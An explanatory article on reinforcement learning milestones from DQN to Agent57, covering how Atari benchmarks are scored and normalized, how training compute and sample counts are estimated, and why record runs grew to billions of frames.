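# Compute and sample requirements of reinforcement learning milestones, from deep Q-networks to multi-task agents

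## What counts as a milestone in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Since 2013, researchers have measured much of their progress on games, which provide a score and allow comparison with human players. A milestone is usually the first time an agent reaches a specified score or beats a specified opponent at a particular task. Examples include human-level play on Atari 2600 games and victories over professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

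Record-setting runs have used more and more computation and game experience, while the amount needed to repeat an old result has fallen. Comparing the requirements of two runs only makes sense if both achieved the same result. This is hard to establish on Atari because it depends on how researchers count experience, how they average scores over dozens of games, and whom they chose as the human baseline.

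### The learning loop

Atari Pong illustrates all the parts. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. The agent moves the right-hand paddle and a computer opponent moves the left. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent has six actions: stay, up or down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset.

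At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen image) and picks an action. The game then returns the next observation and a reward, which in Pong is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The observation, action, reward and next observation make up one sample. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One full game is an episode, with a total reward between −21 and 21.

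Most actions bring no immediate reward. A paddle movement may decide a point many steps later, so the agent needs to estimate the reward still to come, called the value of a situation or of an action in it. The agent usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts as about 0.37 points.

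Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), plotted the value of each action for an agent that had learned Pong. As the ball approached, every action had a value of about 0.7. A moment later, the value of "up" was still high, but the value of "down" had dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point.

### The deep Q-network

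The agent in that plot was a deep Q-network, or DQN, built at the London company DeepMind. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first presented it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and the 2015 paper extended it to 49. DQN builds on Q-learning, a method that was already decades old. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards. Earlier Atari agents mostly computed such values from hand-designed visual features. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) singles out DQN for going "end-to-end", from raw pixels to joystick actions.

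The 2015 version works as follows.

1. The program shrinks each 210 × 160 colour screen to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacks the latest four, so that the network can tell which way the ball is moving.
2. A neural network turns the stack into one number per available action, its estimate of Q for that action. A single pass through the network gives all of them.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except that with probability ε it acts at random in order to explore. ε starts at 1, falls to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.
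4. The resulting sample goes into a replay buffer, a store of the latest million samples.
5. The program draws 32 samples at random from the buffer and computes a target for each: y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. If the episode ended, the target is just r.
6. It adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².
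7. Q̂ in step 5 is the target network, an older copy of the main network. The program refreshes the copy at fixed intervals and leaves it alone in between.

Suppose the network estimates the value of "up" at 0.70, nobody scores, and the target network's highest estimate for the next screen is 0.80. The target is then 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79, so the update raises the 0.70 estimate slightly. When the agent wins a point, the +1 reward is included in the target for that move, and later updates carry its effect back to the moves that led to it.

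The replay buffer and the target network are meant to stabilize training, because neural networks and Q-learning had a reputation for diverging when combined. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data. Drawing samples at random from a large replay buffer breaks up the repetition and lets the program use each sample many times. The stored samples come from older versions of the policy, so replay only works with off-policy methods such as Q-learning. The target network is needed because an update that raises Q for one screen tends to raise it for the next screen as well, which moves the target away from the estimate. The 2013 version had no separate target network. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

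How much an agent reuses its stored experience is a design choice, and the usual measure is the replay ratio. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the number of learning updates per agent step. Rainbow, a 2018 agent that added six improvements to DQN, made one update every four steps, a ratio of 1/4. The agent in *Beyond The Rainbow* has a ratio of 1/64. The ratios differ by a factor of 16, but Rainbow uses 32 samples per update and the newer agent uses 256, so the average sample is used about eight times in Rainbow and four times in the newer agent.

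In 2015 DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 Atari games tested. It used the same architecture and tuning parameters for every game, but trained a new network for each one. Mnih and colleagues defined "human-level", the term in the paper's title, as at least 75% of a human tester's score, which DQN reached on 29 games. It did poorly on games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

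### Atari as a benchmark

DQN could run on so many games because a suitable test environment already existed. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) had wrapped an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, in software that presents every game in the same form. The agent gets the screen and up to 18 joystick actions, and the reward is typically the change in the game's score. The researchers wanted varied tasks that people found interesting and that no AI researcher had designed. The console draws 60 frames a second and the emulator can manage up to 6,000, so a day of play can take under 15 minutes, excluding the agent's own computation. The original paper covered 55 games, and later work mostly uses a set of 57.

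An agent normally acts only once every few frames. DQN chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames. This saves computation, because running the emulator takes far less than running the network. It also means that one agent step equals four frames, and papers have not always made clear which they are counting. The 2015 paper gives DQN's training as 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than ten days. The 38-day figure is correct only if the 50 million are agent steps, or 200 million frames, which became the standard training length. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends counting the skipped frames, since the algorithm's designer chooses how many to skip. The Atari 100k test is instead named for its 100,000 agent steps, which equal 400,000 frames, or a little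 under two hours of play.

The rules of play matter as much as the counting. The original emulator has no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude program, the Brute, which scored 6,909 on the game Asterix against 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Time limits also have a large effect. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, pointed out that in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit yields about six times the score of a 5-minute one.

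### Putting 57 games on one scale

A good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Asterix runs to many thousands, so raw scores cannot be averaged. The standard remedy is the human-normalized score, which *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives as:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0% and the reference human scores 100%. In the 2013 results for Pong, random play averaged −20.4, the human −3 and DQN 20. DQN's normalized score is therefore (20 + 20.4) / (−3 + 20.4) = 40.4 / 17.4, or 232%.

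The same calculation gives 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest, a submarine game. Across the seven games tested in 2013, DQN's mean is 143% and its median is 53%. The mean is well above the human level, although DQN beat the human on three of the seven games.

That gap is typical because scores have a floor near zero and often no practical ceiling, so a few easy games can dominate the mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists Breakout, Boxing and Krull as the games that usually do this on Atari 100k. The median avoids this problem, but it is unaffected by almost everything away from the middle, so an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

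Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. One pools the scores from every game and every training run, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Three invented agents, with one run on each of eight games, show how far the choice can matter:

| Agent | Scores on the eight games (%) | Mean | Median | IQM |
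|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 80, 2,100 | **300** | 50 | 50 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | 75 | **120** | 90 |
| C | 90, 90, 90, 100, 100, 150, 150, 150 | 115 | 100 | **110** |

Each agent comes first on one measure.

Agarwal and colleagues also had a statistical reason for the change. Most papers train an agent only three to ten times per game, because more runs take too much compute. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and found that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs. Going from 5 runs to 100 changed the expected median of one algorithm, SPR, by 0.03, while SPR's average lead over a rival was only 0.08. The IQM gives a stable estimate with far fewer runs. Luck may therefore have strongly affected some rankings published before 2021.

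The IQM also has a weakness, because it discards the worst games along with the best. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) examined performance on the worst games. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead, had the highest mean and median of the agents compared on the 57 games, but it scored only 0.03% at the 5th percentile. The paper's own agent, also called Agent57, had a lower mean and median but scored 117% at the 5th percentile. Which agent is better depends on whether one cares about high scores or about not failing on any game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) concluded that no single number is enough and recommended reporting both the mean and the median.

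### Who was the human?

The human scores in the formula came from one person, a professional games tester in the 2015 DQN study. *CALE* (2024), which describes a newer version of the Atari environment, notes that this tester's average scores became the standard for normalizing results. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off and no way to pause, save or reload. DQN had 38 days of play per game. An agent that scores 100% has therefore matched a skilled player with about two hours of practice, but the score does not measure how quickly the agent learned.

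The percentages would have been very different with a different human player as the reference. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner who had never used an Atari and scored 156 on Seaquest, while the expert in the 2013 DQN paper scored 28,010. DQN scored 1,705, which is 6% of the way from random play to the expert's score and roughly 3,300% of the way from random play to the beginner's.

Toromanoff and colleagues argued that beating either kind of player doesn't justify the word "superhuman", and that agents should be measured against world records, just as Go programs are measured against champions. They found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%, while Rainbow's median is about 200%. If the record is set to 100% instead, the median of Rainbow's published scores is 4.2%, and Rainbow beats the record in two games.

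Human records are the right yardstick for claims about the limits of human skill. One drawback is that players set them over several hours, far beyond the usual time limits. Averaging also remains a problem. Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 126% on the record scale, but that mean is a poor guide to how many records it broke. The tester's scores are more practical for tracing compute and sample requirements over time, because many papers since 2015 have used them and 100% marks the same level of play in each.

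The milestones below use several standards. For the Atari entries, the standard is the score of a human games tester. For the others, it is performance against professional opponents, a place in a public ranking or, for Gato, the number of tasks.

| Date | System | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013, February 2015 | DQN | Learned Atari games from screen images; reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
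| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Learned Go without human game records and beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | Reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II |
| March 2020 | Agent57 | Scored above the tester on all 57 Atari games |
| October 2021 | EfficientZero | Passed the tester's level in mean and median score on Atari 100k, after about two hours of play per game |
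| May 2022 | Gato | Handled about 600 tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm, with a single network |

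## How are compute and sample requirements measured?

Research papers often leave out how much computation a training run took, so other researchers have to estimate it. Operation counting calculates the total from the size of the network and the number of examples it processed. A chip-time estimate uses the type of hardware and how long it ran. OpenAI used both methods in *AI and Compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold.

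### Counting operations and timing chips

An operation count uses this formula:

compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples processed

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It consists mostly of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Each multiply-add is two operations, which accounts for the factor of 2. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The two passes together therefore take about as much compute as three forward passes, which accounts for the factor of 3. Each example counts once for every time the network trains on it.

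The chip-time formula is:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in use. Papers rarely report it. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs), which do most neural network training, and 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs).

The two formulas give nearly the same result for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At 33% utilization, that comes to about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, and the network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for which the operation-counting formula gives about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI published both kinds of estimate for four other systems, and the two differed by at most about 40%.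 It aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of notable AI models, follows similar rules today. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that database, its staff prefer operation counts because chip-time estimates usually require a guess about utilization. They put typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. Each database entry also carries a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval:

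| Label | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way |
| Likely | factor of 10 |
| Speculative | factor of about 31 |

If utilization is the only value that has to be guessed, the estimate normally stays in the narrowest uncertainty band. Not knowing the number format can matter more, because many chips run faster on less precise numbers. For the medical model MedBERT, the missing format could change the estimate by a factor of four. When developers disclose very little, Epoch AI may infer compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns in its guide against using those entries to study how scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular.

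### The compute used to train DQN

OpenAI's operation count for DQN uses the small network from 2013. The first layer slides 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels across an 84 × 84 screen, four pixels at a time, so each filter is applied at 20 × 20 positions. OpenAI assumed an input of three images, so the layer needs 20 × 20 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 3, or about 1.23 million, multiply-adds. The second layer and the fully connected layer need about 0.66 million each, for a total of 2.55 million.

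OpenAI put the number of updates at 5 million, each on 32 examples:

2.55 million × 5 million × 32 × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

OpenAI lists the result as 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet took about 200 times as much.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 2013 network took four images, not three, which adds 16% to the estimate, but the number of updates matters more. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames, and their published algorithm makes one update per agent step. They therefore made about 2.5 million updates if they were counting emulator frames, or 10 million if they were counting agent steps. OpenAI's figure of 5 million lies between the two.

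The 2015 network was larger and trained for longer. Mnih and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the first two layers, added a third layer of filters and doubled the fully connected layer to 512 units. Training took 12.5 million updates, according to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017), which compares a rebuilt version of the system with DeepMind's original code. The code makes one update every four agent steps, and training ran for 50 million steps (200 million frames).

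| | 2013 network, as OpenAI counted it | 2015 network |
|---|---|---|
| First filter layer (multiply-adds) | 1.23 million | 3.28 million |
| Second filter layer | 0.66 million | 2.65 million |
| Third filter layer | none | 1.81 million |
| Fully connected layer | 0.66 million | 1.61 million |
| Output layer | not counted | 0.01 million |
| Total per forward pass | 2.55 million | 9.35 million |
| Updates | 5 million | 12.5 million |
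| Examples per update | 32 | 32 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **2.4 × 10^15** | **2.2 × 10^16** |

The 2015 version therefore used about nine times as much compute as the 2013 version. Reading the 2015 paper's "50 million frames" as emulator frames would give only 5.6 × 10^15. A figure for "DQN's compute" is hard to interpret without the version and the length of training. Epoch AI's narrowest error band would not cover the gap between the two versions, because it describes uncertainty about a single run.

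Chip-time estimates are much less accurate for DQN than for AlexNet. In 2013, 50,000 updates took roughly 30 minutes, so 5 million would have taken about 50 hours. If the program ran on one GPU with a peak speed of 1.5 trillion operations a second, typical of the time, then assuming the usual 33% utilization gives an estimate of 9 × 10^16 FLOP, more than 35 times the operation count. Real utilization would have been around 1%, probably because a small network with 32 examples per update cannot keep a GPU busy, especially when the program also has to stop and play the game.

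Chip time also gives a misleading estimate of compute for the 2015 deep Q-network. On Roderick and colleagues' equipment, DeepMind's code took about ten and a half days to train on one game, while their own code took about three. Both programs trained for the same number of steps, but DeepMind's would appear to use 3.5 times as much compute if estimated from chip time. Operation counts are therefore much safer than chip time for small reinforcement learning systems.

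### What the count leaves out

An operation count covers the network's learning in one successful run. For the 2015 DQN, some of the other costs are easy to estimate:

- **Computing targets.** For every example, the target network makes its own forward pass on the next screen. That raises the 3 in the formula to 4 and the total to 3.0 × 10^16 FLOP.
- **Choosing actions.** The agent makes up to one forward pass per step, or 50 million in all. This adds only about 4%, because DQN trains on eight examples for every action it takes. The share would be larger for an agent that trains less per step or searches through many possible moves before acting.
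- **Running the emulator.** At its top speed of 6,000 frames a second, the emulator needs a little over nine hours to produce 200 million frames. This work consists of simulating a game console, so it does not appear in a count of neural network operations.
- **Other games.** The separate networks for all 49 games together come to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, about twice as much as AlexNet.

The compute used for tuning and failed runs is harder to estimate. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five games because a systematic search would have taken too much compute. The totals above exclude those trial runs. Development can use far more compute than the final run, and most published figures leave out development compute.

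### Counting samples

Samples should be easier to count than operations, as long as a paper distinguishes frames from agent steps. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) equates 50 million frames with 10 million agent steps and 2.5 million updates for agents that hold each action for five frames. The 2015 DQN run had four times as many frames and five times as many steps and updates.

In the first Atari benchmarks, every agent trained for a fixed number of episodes. Machado and colleagues pointed out that this is misleading, because in many games better play makes an episode last longer. An agent that learned early therefore got more experience than slower learners. Measuring training in frames instead of episodes removes that advantage.

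The number of samples needed to reach a score also depends on what information the agent gets about the game. During training, DQN treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, which is a strong hint that losing lives is bad. Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without this hint. In Breakout, the agent with the hint improved much faster, but the agent without it had reached a similar score by about halfway through training. In Seaquest, the agent with the hint stayed ahead throughout. Machado and colleagues recommend leaving the hint out because it is specific to certain games and its benefit is questionable.

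It is not always clear when an agent has reached a score. Roderick and colleagues describe DQN agents that averaged over 400 points in Breakout and then, after more training, only about 200. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by saving the network that did best in periodic tests. Counting samples until an agent first reaches a score gives a smaller requirement than counting until it stays there.

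### Fixed scores and fixed budgets

Researchers can track progress by fixing the budget and comparing scores, or by fixing the score and comparing the resources needed to reach it. Atari research mostly fixes the budget, at 200 million frames or at the 100,000 agent steps of Atari 100k. This gives every algorithm a score, including those that play badly. However, these budgets limit only the number of samples, so an agent may still use any amount of compute per sample.

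Score improvements are also hard to interpret. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the example of two image classifiers that each improve by five percentage points. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy cuts the first classifier's errors by slightly less than half, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts the second's by a factor of 500.

Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by fixing the score. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The AlexNet they trained reached 79.1%. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the collection and by the number of passes through it (epochs)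 the network needed to reach that level.

| Network | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 1/4.3 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 1/44 |

VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so a network can score higher without being more efficient. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. That is about five and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one roughly every 16 months, which is the figure in the paper. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

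The factor of 44 depends heavily on the exact threshold. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, which by the same arithmetic gives a doubling time of about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a much higher threshold, the 92.9% reached by ResNet-50, a 2015 network, and again got 17 months. In this case, the threshold affected the estimated rate of progress much less than it affected the total gain.

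Training details had a larger effect. The standard recipe cuts the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, by a factor of ten after 30 epochs. Many networks passed AlexNet's level at epoch 31, just after the cut. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, while final accuracy barely changed. Nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach a modest accuracy quickly, so the study probably understates how efficient they could be.

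A fixed-score study also misses any progress made before someone first reaches the score. Hernandez and Brown guessed that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, to play Go equally well. Their method would not count that reduction in compute, because nobody trained the scaled-up DQN. It measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing result falls, which is only one part of algorithmic progress.

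In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) applied the same design to samples, using training curves from published papers. These curves are less reliable in reinforcement learning than in image recognition because two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different results.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, so every score depends partly on luck. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. The gap between the 95th-percentile and 5th-percentile runs averaged about 17 points for DQN and 14 for Rainbow, on a scale where the full range of scores is 100. In their image-recognition experiments, the gap was never more than 5 points.

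Some differences between algorithms are large enough to see despite this noise. Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, so even a few runs would rank the two correctly. Most new algorithms improve on competing ones by much less.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how many runs it takes to detect an improvement on Atari 100k. They compared the algorithm SPR with a hypothetical copy of it with every score raised by a fixed percentage. Using median scores, they needed about 25 runs per game to confirm a 25% improvement and about 100 to confirm a 10% one. The medians of two sets of 100 unaltered SPR runs could still differ by 20%.

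Their 100-run experiments also cast doubt on some published rankings. OTR had ranked above DER, another version of Rainbow adapted for small amounts of data, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. DER had also appeared worse than a third algorithm, CURL, but the published CURL results came from a scoring method that picks out maximum scores, whereas DER's came from the end of training. When DER was scored by CURL's method, it did far better than CURL.

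Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing a 95% confidence interval with every average. If one repeated an entire experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. They calculate it with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
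2. Compute the IQM of the scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and keep the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

In their tests, the intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. On the 200-million-frame benchmark, the intervals for Rainbow and M-IQN, a later algorithm whose developers had reported a higher median, overlapped substantially. Overlap does not prove that two algorithms are equally good. The way to settle that question is to calculate an interval for the difference between them.

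A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20/√n, where n is the number of runs. That is about 9 points with 5 runs and 2 points with 100, but someone who trains a single agent still faces the full 20-point spread. Tanaka and Mahmood argue that papers should report the spread as well. In one of their tests, where an agent had to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of runs of the popular algorithm PPO failed altogether. The average number of samples needed to reach a good score is then undefined, because some runs never reach one.

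More runs would solve most of these problems, but they require a lot of compute. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of 50 or more games at the standard 200 million frames. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take over 20,000 GPU-days, or about 55 years on a single GPU. Their own 100-run study was feasible because Atari 100k training is short, but it still required 13,000 training runs for five algorithms on 26 games.

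## Why did record Atari scores come to use billions of frames?

In 2015 DQN trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game. By 2020 Agent57 was training on up to 90 billion, about 450 times as many. Researchers could collect frames faster by then because they had learned to run hundreds of copies of a game at once. The goal had also changed, as Agent57 was meant to beat the human tester on every game in the set, and a handful of games needed far more experience than the rest.

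### From 200 million frames to 90 billion

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, lists the number of frames used to set several earlier records. The table also includes DQN and Agent57, and shows the frames as hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

| System | Published | Frames per game | Equivalent play time | Median score |
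|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 38.6 days | 79% |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 434% |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 1,921% |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 11 years | 2,041% |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 78–90 billion | 41–48 years | 1,933% |

Each total is for one game, because all five agents start from scratch on every game.

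Agent57 has two reported frame counts, one for reaching the milestone and one for the full training run. Puigdomènech and colleagues report that the agent passed the human tester's score on its last remaining game after 78 billion frames. Training continued after that. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives Agent57's final scores as those at 90 billion frames, and Dorner uses the same total.

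Dorner estimates that the number of frames used by the most ambitious projects doubled about every seven months between 2015 and 2020. Using either frame count for Agent57 gives nearly the same result. Growth from 200 million to 90 billion frames in 61 months means a doubling every 6.9 months, and growth to 78 billion means a doubling every 7.1 months.

Dorner gives the play time for 200 million frames as 38.6 hours, but at 60 frames a second it is 38.6 days. Dorner's figure of 47.6 years for 90 billion frames is correct.

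The growth was also less steady than a single doubling time implies. Frames per game rose 114-fold in the 37 months between DQN and Ape-X, doubling every five and a half months. Over the next two years they rose only fourfold, and MuZero set its record with about half as many frames as R2D2. Most of the increase therefore came when agents moved from playing a single copy of the game to playing hundreds at once.

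### Many actors, one learner

DQN alternates between playing and learning on one machine. It took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, which is about 240 frames a second. At that rate, 78 billion frames would have taken ten years.

Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, separated playing from training. Their system, Ape-X, simultaneously runs 360 actors, which only play, and one learner, which only trains the network.

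1. Each actor runs its own copy of the game on one CPU core and chooses actions with its own copy of the network.
2. The actor sends its samples in groups of 50 to a shared replay buffer. It attaches a priority to each sample, based on how far the network's value estimate was from its target.
3. The learner, running on a GPU, draws 512 samples at a time and favours those with high priority. It updates the network and revises the priorities.
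4. Every 400 frames, or a little under three seconds, each actor copies the learner's latest weights.

The actors also explore at different rates, from one that takes a random action less than 0.1% of the time to one that does so 40% of the time. Because many policies feed one replay buffer, the learning has to be off-policy.

Ape-X runs 360 actors, each producing about 139 frames a second, for a total of 50,000. With four frames to an agent step, that is about 12,500 new samples a second. The learner processes 19 batches of 512 a second, or about 9,700 samples, so it uses the average sample about 0.8 times, compared with eight times in DQN. Over a whole run, Ape-X generated 114 times as many frames as DQN but trained on only about ten times as many examples, so frame counts from this period greatly overstate the growth in learning computation.

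Collecting more samples can improve an agent's scores even if it uses most of them once or never. Horgan and colleagues trained agents on six games for 35 hours with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors. Scores consistently improved as the number of actors rose, although the learner made updates at the same rate in every case.

Adding actors could have raised scores by refreshing the replay buffer faster, so that its contents came from more recent versions of the policy. To test this, Horgan and colleagues ran 32 actors and stored every sample eight times, which refreshed the buffer as fast as 256 actors would. The scores did not match those of the 256-actor run, and duplicating samples sometimes made them worse. Limiting the actors to six levels of randomness, instead of the full range, made results only slightly worse. They concluded that the benefit came largely from the additional experience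 itself, which helps the agent find better strategies and avoid overfitting to a narrow set of situations.

R2D2 kept this division of labour and added memory. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next and can use information that is no longer on the screen. Replay is harder with such a network, because a stored internal state was computed with older weights and may no longer fit the current ones. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues developed a training procedure that handles this problem in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, and the resulting agent roughly quadrupled the previous record on the 57 games.

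### Why training got faster as frames increased

Between DQN and MuZero, frames per game rose 100-fold while training time fell 19-fold, from 9.5 days to 12 hours. Together, these changes give Dorner's figure of a 1,900-fold increase in frames processed per second.

| System | Hardware per game | Training time | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 GPU | 9.5 days | 240 |
| Ape-X | 376 CPU cores and 1 GPU | 5 days | 53,000 |
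| R2D2 | Hundreds of CPU cores and 1 GPU | 5 days | 87,000 |
| MuZero | 40 TPUs | 12 hours | 460,000 |

MuZero trained in less time than DQN but used more computation. It ran on 40 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for half a day per game. That is 20 chip-days, about twice DQN's 9.5, and each TPU was much faster than the chip DQN used.

MuZero used 32 of its 40 TPUs to play and the other eight to train the network. Playing takes so much computation because MuZero runs a search before each action, using a learned model of the game. Given a situation and a possible action, the model predicts the reward, the value of the resulting situation and which actions look promising there. The search repeats this for 50 simulated steps, extending the most promising lines of play. Twenty billion frames contain five billion decisions, so MuZero made up to 250 billion simulated steps per game to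 generate its experience.

The search also improves learning, since the network trains to match the search's choices as well as the rewards that followed. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this effect in Ms. Pac-Man by replacing the search with Q-learning while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The modified agent matched R2D2's final performance, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The search may partly explain why MuZero set a record with fewer frames than R2D2, although the comparison covers only one game.

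Agent57 went back to CPU actors and a single GPU. Its 256 actors each made about 260 environment steps a second, or roughly 67,000 in total. At that rate, 78 billion frames would have taken about two weeks if a step means one frame, or a little over three days if it means an agent step of four frames.

### The parts of Agent57

Puigdomènech and colleagues built Agent57 from R2D2 through an intermediate agent called Never Give Up. Agent57 uses R2D2's recurrent memory but trains it on sequences of 160 steps, about 11 seconds of play, instead of 80. The longer sequences slowed learning at first but led to slightly higher final scores, with the largest gain in the space game Solaris.

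Never Give Up supplied a novelty reward. In Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points, and random exploration almost never finds them. With 18 possible actions, the chance of hitting on one particular sequence of just ten is about 1 in 3.6 trillion. Agent57 therefore also rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = game reward + β × (short-term novelty × long-term novelty)

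Short-term novelty measures how different the current situation is from earlier ones in the same episode. It is based only on features that the agent can influence, so a flickering background does not count as novel. Long-term novelty is a multiplier between 1 and 5 that shrinks as the situation becomes familiar over the whole of training. The bonus is the product of short-term novelty, this multiplier and a weight β, which sets how much novelty counts. With β at 0.3, short-term novelty of 0.5 and a multiplier of 4, the bonus is 0.6. Once the multiplier has fallen to 1, the bonus for the same situation is 0.15.

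No single β or discount factor γ suits every game, so Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own pair of values. They range from a policy with no novelty reward (β = 0) and a long horizon (γ = 0.9999) to one with a large novelty reward (β = 0.3) and a short horizon (γ = 0.99). A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value under the first policy and 0.004% under the second.

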